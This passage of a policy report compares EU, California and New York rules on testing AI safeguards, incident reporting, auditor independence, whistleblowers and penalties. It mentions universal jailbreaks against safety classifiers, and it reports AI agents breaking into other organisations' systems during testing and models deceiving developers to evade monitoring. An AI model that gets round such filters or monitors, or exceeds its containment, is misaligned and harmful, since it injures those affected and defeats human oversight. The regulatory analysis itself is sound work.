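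The assumption behind this calculation understates the risk in one way, because later attackers can learn from each other and share whatever works, and overstates it in another, because most of the 10,000 attackers would be much less skilled than a professional tester. The result also does not account for methods that none of the testers thought of.

Test results also go out of date. In February 2026, researchers at the UK institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers without inside access to the system. The thousands of hours people had spent attacking earlier versions were good evidence about human attackers at that time, but nobody could have used them to predict this attack. The researchers added that the attack triggered the filters many times, which suggests that a developer watching for such patterns across many messages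 would have a good chance of noticing it.

Developers change their safeguards too. A company may loosen a filter after complaints from biologists, or connect the model to new tools, and the old test result then no longer describes the current product. To rely on a test, a regulator needs to know exactly which model version and filter settings the testers attacked, and whether customers got the same ones.

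A developer that has signed the Code must update its Model Report if better testing methods suggest that its assessment was materially inaccurate. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception is a weak point because attackers can get better at bypassing safeguards while the model stays the same. The developer would still have to update the report after a serious change in the evidence, but that depends on the developer noticing the change.

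The time skilled testers need to break a safeguard, as in the institute's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours, is more useful evidence than a pass or fail. Even if every safeguard eventually breaks, a regulator can check whether one company's filter lasts far less long than its competitors' filters. The figure depends on the testers and on luck, so it would make a poor legal limit, but it would give the AI Office a basis for arguing that a signatory's criteria are too lenient.

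In California and New York, the same evidence has legal effect only if it exposes a broken promise or a false claim.

### Who is independent enough, and who is available

The developer usually picks and pays its own examiner. Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The audit clause also doesn't address consulting, so a firm that helped write a developer's framework might later audit compliance with it.

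California's AB 1405 is better on this point. It forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, or to assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later has a reason to be lenient.

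Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, bringing down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. California's agency will have more limited oversight powers, allowing it to investigate complaints and remove auditors from its register. The Illinois audit clause does not provide for anyone to inspect the auditors.

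A government institute avoids the problem of fees, but the UK institute relies on developers to give it access to their models, and a developer that disliked its findings could share less next time. The Code reduces that risk for signatories by requiring them to find a qualified evaluator for each new model that isn't "similarly safe or safer", but it doesn't guarantee access for any particular evaluator.

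Qualified testers are also scarce. Testing a biological safeguard properly takes people who can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen and people who are good at getting models to misbehave, all working under tight security. Few organisations have all of this, and developers compete for the same specialists. The Code allows for a possible shortage by making an exception when a developer searches for qualified testers and can't find them.

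Illinois may find auditors more easily because it requires less. An accounting firm with experience contracting safety experts could meet the state's competence requirement, and such firms are used to checking records against a framework. They would be well placed to determine whether a promised test took place, but few could repeat the test.

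## How regulators learn of failures and what they can do

When someone gets past a safeguard, the developer usually finds out before officials do, because it keeps the logs. The EU's Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore require developers to report certain failures by a deadline. Nearly all of these failures involve harm that has already happened. The Code has looser rules for safeguard flaws that a developer finds before anyone has exploited them, and the two state laws have almost none.

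### Incident reports

| | The Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | A "serious incident" in which its model played a part | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 72 hours |
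| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same as in California |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional | Optional |

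The deadlines in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues run from the day the signatory learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model played a direct or indirect part in an incident. If an attacker used a jailbroken model to do lasting damage to a power grid, the developer would have two days to report it. Because such harm usually happens outside the developer's systems, signatories must also monitor police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and business customers to report incidents.

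The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the signatory's response. It need not explain why the safeguards failed, because the root cause analysis, which must describe "any failures or circumventions" of safeguards, can follow later. The AI Office could therefore know for several weeks that a model had contributed to an attack without knowing which filter the attacker got around. Under the recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file one.

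SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Misuse is more likely to fall under two of them: unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, and "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The other two concern the model's own conduct. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

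It can be hard to tell whether a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose an extremist uses a model to make a nerve agent and kills twelve people. This is well below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so on a literal reading no catastrophic risk has materialised and the developer does not have to report the attack. But one could argue that there was a real risk of a mass killing, and that the attack was that risk materialising on a smaller scale. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports this second reading, but the literal one fits the words better. A sensible company would report the attack anyway, and the Code would require a report within ten days.

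A signatory that discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign today would probably have five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because people supervised the attack and Anthropic reported no deaths.

The text that the New York State Senate published copies California's list of incidents but gives developers 72 hours to report them, compared with 15 days in California. Infobae also reported the 72-hour figure when Governor Hochul signed the final version. New York's deadline also starts sooner, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't postpone it by leaving an internal investigation open. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a developer could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended.

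California and New York require a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as reportable, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer can therefore file a complete report without mentioning its safeguards. Members of the public may also file reports, but officials have to review only those from developers. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised annual summaries, California from 1 January 2027 and New York a year later.

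### A jailbreak that nobody has used yet

Suppose a developer has released a model that could help a novice with a dangerous pathogen, and relies on an output filter to prevent this. Two months later, the developer's own testers find a universal jailbreak that defeats the filter on every biological question they try. They search the logs and find no sign that a customer has used the jailbreak.

In California this does not appear to be a reportable incident. Nobody has gained access to the parameters, nobody has been hurt, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The fourth kind of incident requires the *model* to deceive its developer, whereas here a person is tricking the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, even if the testers think an attack is likely any day, because the imminent risk must come from something that already counts as a "critical safety incident."

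SB 53 doesn't require the developer to repair the filter either, unless the developer promised to do so in its framework. But if the developer had advertised that skilled testers found no universal jailbreak, the ban on false statements would bar it from repeating the claim after its own testers found one. It would not have to publish another transparency report until it deployed a new or substantially modified model.

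New York's definition is identical, so the result is the same. The state's new office could change that by using its power to add reporting requirements, since the examples in the act are not exhaustive.

The Code treats the discovery more seriously, though not as a serious incident. It defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. A working jailbreak on a live model fits this definition reasonably well, although a signatory might argue that it covers only narrowly averted attacks, not weaknesses found in tests. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but a weakness of this kind can trigger two other procedures, whether or not it counts as a near miss.

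A signatory must carry out a framework assessment ahead of the annual schedule if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its framework or will do so. The Code gives safeguards that have become "materially less effective" as an example. If the assessment suggests that the signatory may fail to follow its framework in future, it must plan remedies. After the assessment, it must update the framework as appropriate and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. The Code doesn't require it to send the assessment itself.

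The other procedure is an update to the Model Report, the document in which the signatory justified the release. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It must then repeat the full risk assessment and, if the risk is no longer acceptable, strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A signatory whose report named a universal jailbreak as a condition that would invalidate its case would find it hard to argue against an update after one is found. But a signatory that also monitors accounts could conclude that monitoring would have caught any attacker in time, so the safety margin held and no update was necessary.

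Near misses involving a similar model also count. If a jailbreak works on a competitor's similar model, a signatory may have to check its own justification, even if nobody has tried the jailbreak on its model.

These procedures are slow compared with the incident deadlines. The signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to give it to the AI Office. If the new assessment took six weeks, the AI Office would learn of the jailbreak about seven weeks after the testers found it, whereas it would learn of a serious cyberattack within five days. The signatory can still release a fix before it finishes the reassessment. The Code requires it to wait only if the change it is releasing made the update necessary, and here the jailbreak made it necessary.

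Other industries collect reports of this kind. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. Close calls are far more common than crashes, so regulators learn from them sooner. A similar duty for AI would need a high threshold, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and officials could not do much with a stream of minor ones. A collection of working jailbreaks would also be a target for theft. Both problems would be much smaller if developers only had to send a short, confidential notice that a safeguard against biological weapons had failed and that they were repairing it. The notice wouldn't have to include the jailbreak.

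### Employees and other informants

In the jailbreak case, California is most likely to learn of the failure from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act could therefore protect a tester whose managers refuse to repair the filter, even though the refusal breaks no rule.

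Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the tester but not an engineer in another department who notices that a promised filter is missing. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The new section doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal or other punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

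In the EU, a 2019 directive protects whistleblowers, and the AI Act applies it to people who report breaches of the Act. The Code adds little that is firm, since it lists a non-retaliation policy and yearly reminders to staff of their protections only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. These companies have a legal right to complain that a developer has broken the Act, including its duties on systemic risk, as Mondaq explains. They may notice a weak safeguard early because they see how the model behaves with their own customers.

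New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but it leaves in place the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The act's own reporting channel is for critical safety incidents, so an employee worried about a jailbreak that no one has used would do better to write to the Attorney General.

### What the European Commission can do

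The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request documents and information from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act without waiting for a report. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can under Article 92 evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request under Article 93 that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

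In the jailbreak case, the AI Office could ask for the signatory's record of why it did not update its Model Report, and then try to bypass the filter. It could also ask for more access than a customer has. If the filter failed, the Commission could press for a better one or for limits on the model's availability. A recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies would stay in use.

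The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. According to Mondaq, the Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, which are much easier to prove than an inadequate filter. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments made under a code of practice.

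The AI Office may not have the staff and equipment for all this. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in an answer covered by Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these environments are ready, the Commission will probably depend heavily on outside experts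 or the developers' own systems.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Published accounts of these requests differ on several points.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the EU's information requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

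The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) report that more than 30 companies received requests, but it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq ties the figure of 30 to a separate set of requests about copyright and training data, which would mean that a smaller, unpublished number received the safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Virkkunen later described the recipients as all the main AI companies, so the omissions were probably few.

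The accounts also differ on whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring one. But Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information", and elsewhere in EU law a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq also describes voluntary requests, but only for AI *systems*, the products built on models. For models, Article 91 requires the developer to supply what the Commission requests, and Virkkunen had said beforehand that requests would become mandatory in August. Mondaq's account is therefore more convincing. The recipients can tell whether the requests were binding, because a request must state its legal basis.

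The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and the monitoring of models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The questions on outside testing and monitoring matter most for misuse, because the answers should show who has attacked a developer's filters and whether the developer would notice customers doing the same. None of the accounts mentions a question about how long a safeguard withstood attack.

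The requests followed two incidents that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Although these incidents were failures to contain a model, not cases of people misusing one, they are the best evidence so far of how well incident reporting works.

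Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If a reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, it never starts for incidents the developer doesn't notice.

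On 6 November the Commission therefore sent both companies further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. All the companies had answered the August requests by then, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. Virkkunen called formal investigations a possible next step.

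Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, had relayed a Euronews report in October that the Commission was already investigating both companies, but could not confirm it. According to Euronews, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. The difference between an investigation and a request for information may be only one of wording, since such a request is a preliminary step towards a formal investigation.

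The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's powers. The Code expressly covers risks during development, but it can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have less power over models in testing than over those on the market. That would matter less for misuse by the public, which normally begins after release. It isn't obvious when a model that only a few vetted partners can use has reached the market, so misuse of such a model would be a harder case.

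### What state officials can do

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states penalize large developers for the same failures, including not reporting an incident and not complying with their own frameworks.

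Neither act defines what counts as a single violation. If Marsh, the invented developer that dropped its promised filters, sells its model without them for 200 days, it may have committed one violation or 200. The daily count is hard to defend in New York, because the legislature set a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement but wrote no daily penalty for breaking a framework. SB 53 has no daily penalty to support the same argument, but it doesn't mention counting violations by day either.

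A court order to stop the conduct may be more useful than a fine, but neither act provides for one. Other state laws might allow one. California's Unfair Competition Law and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law let the attorneys general ask a court to halt unlawful business practices, though New York's law covers only repeated or persistent ones. Both AI acts leave other remedies in place, so an attorney general could try to get a court to make Marsh keep its promise. A developer would object that the legislature deliberately chose penalties alone.

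Neither California's act nor New York's gives officials access to a model or allows them to run an evaluation, so no state body has a clear right to test one. The centre at Binghamton University that is meant to help New York would depend on developers' cooperation.

Officials have two partial substitutes. They can open an ordinary account and try to jailbreak the product, though they would see only the version with its safeguards on, and the developer might detect the attempts and close the account. The attorneys general can also use their general powers to subpoena records during an investigation, such as test results and the engineers' messages about the missing filter. Those records would probably be enough to prove that Marsh broke its promise. They would be less useful for proving that a safeguard is weak, but having a weak safeguard does not by itself violate either act.

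### Penalties for a developer with $40 billion in revenue

Suppose Marsh has annual revenue of $40 billion.

| | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time Marsh takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | $1.2 billion | 3 percent | 11 days |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.0025 percent | 13 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025 percent | 13 minutes |
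| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.0075 percent | 39 minutes |

If Marsh dropped its filters and claimed in its release documents that they were active, it would face penalties of up to $2 million in California. In New York the maximum would be $4 million if the false claim counts as a later violation. Together, these penalties would equal about 80 minutes of Marsh's revenue. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to match the European maximum.

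The comparison makes the EU look somewhat stronger than it is. A fine must fit the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission would have to prove that Marsh breached the AI Act. A broken promise might not be enough to prove that. The state case against Marsh is far simpler. Still, the Commission has imposed large fines under other EU technology laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms, according to etailment.

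For a company of Marsh's size, the state penalties are too small to deter it on their own. If leaving out the filters made the product faster and brought in extra revenue equal to even one hour's worth, that would cover four maximum penalties in California. A state case would hurt the company more through bad publicity, internal records made public in court, and a finding that could help anyone suing over actual harm. Even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is only about 0.2 percent of revenue.

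### SB 53 in practice and the federal challenge

Little is publicly known about how California has enforced SB 53 in its first year. The Attorney General would not confirm an investigation into the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, but she did not name the states or the laws concerned. The annual reports due from January 2027 should give some indication of how many incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed and how many employees have come forward, but they won't name any company.

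The larger uncertainty is whether federal action will override the state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't override a state law by order alone. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state requirements of this kind, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

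Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That probably makes the next Congress less likely to remove state rules without putting federal ones in their place, though it could still reach a compromise that replaces them with national safety rules.

Agencies in California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply with the state's reporting rule by meeting the federal one. New York requires a developer that does this to send it a copy of every report. California has no such requirement, so its officials could stop learning of incidents that developers now report to them.

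SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if a defence contract required a version of the model without certain filters, the developer could probably supply it even if it had promised in its framework to keep them on.

If Congress overrode SB 53, the act would lapse only "to the extent" that federal law displaced it, and a severability clause would keep the rest in force. A federal law that covered only frameworks and incident reports might therefore leave California's whistleblower protections in place.
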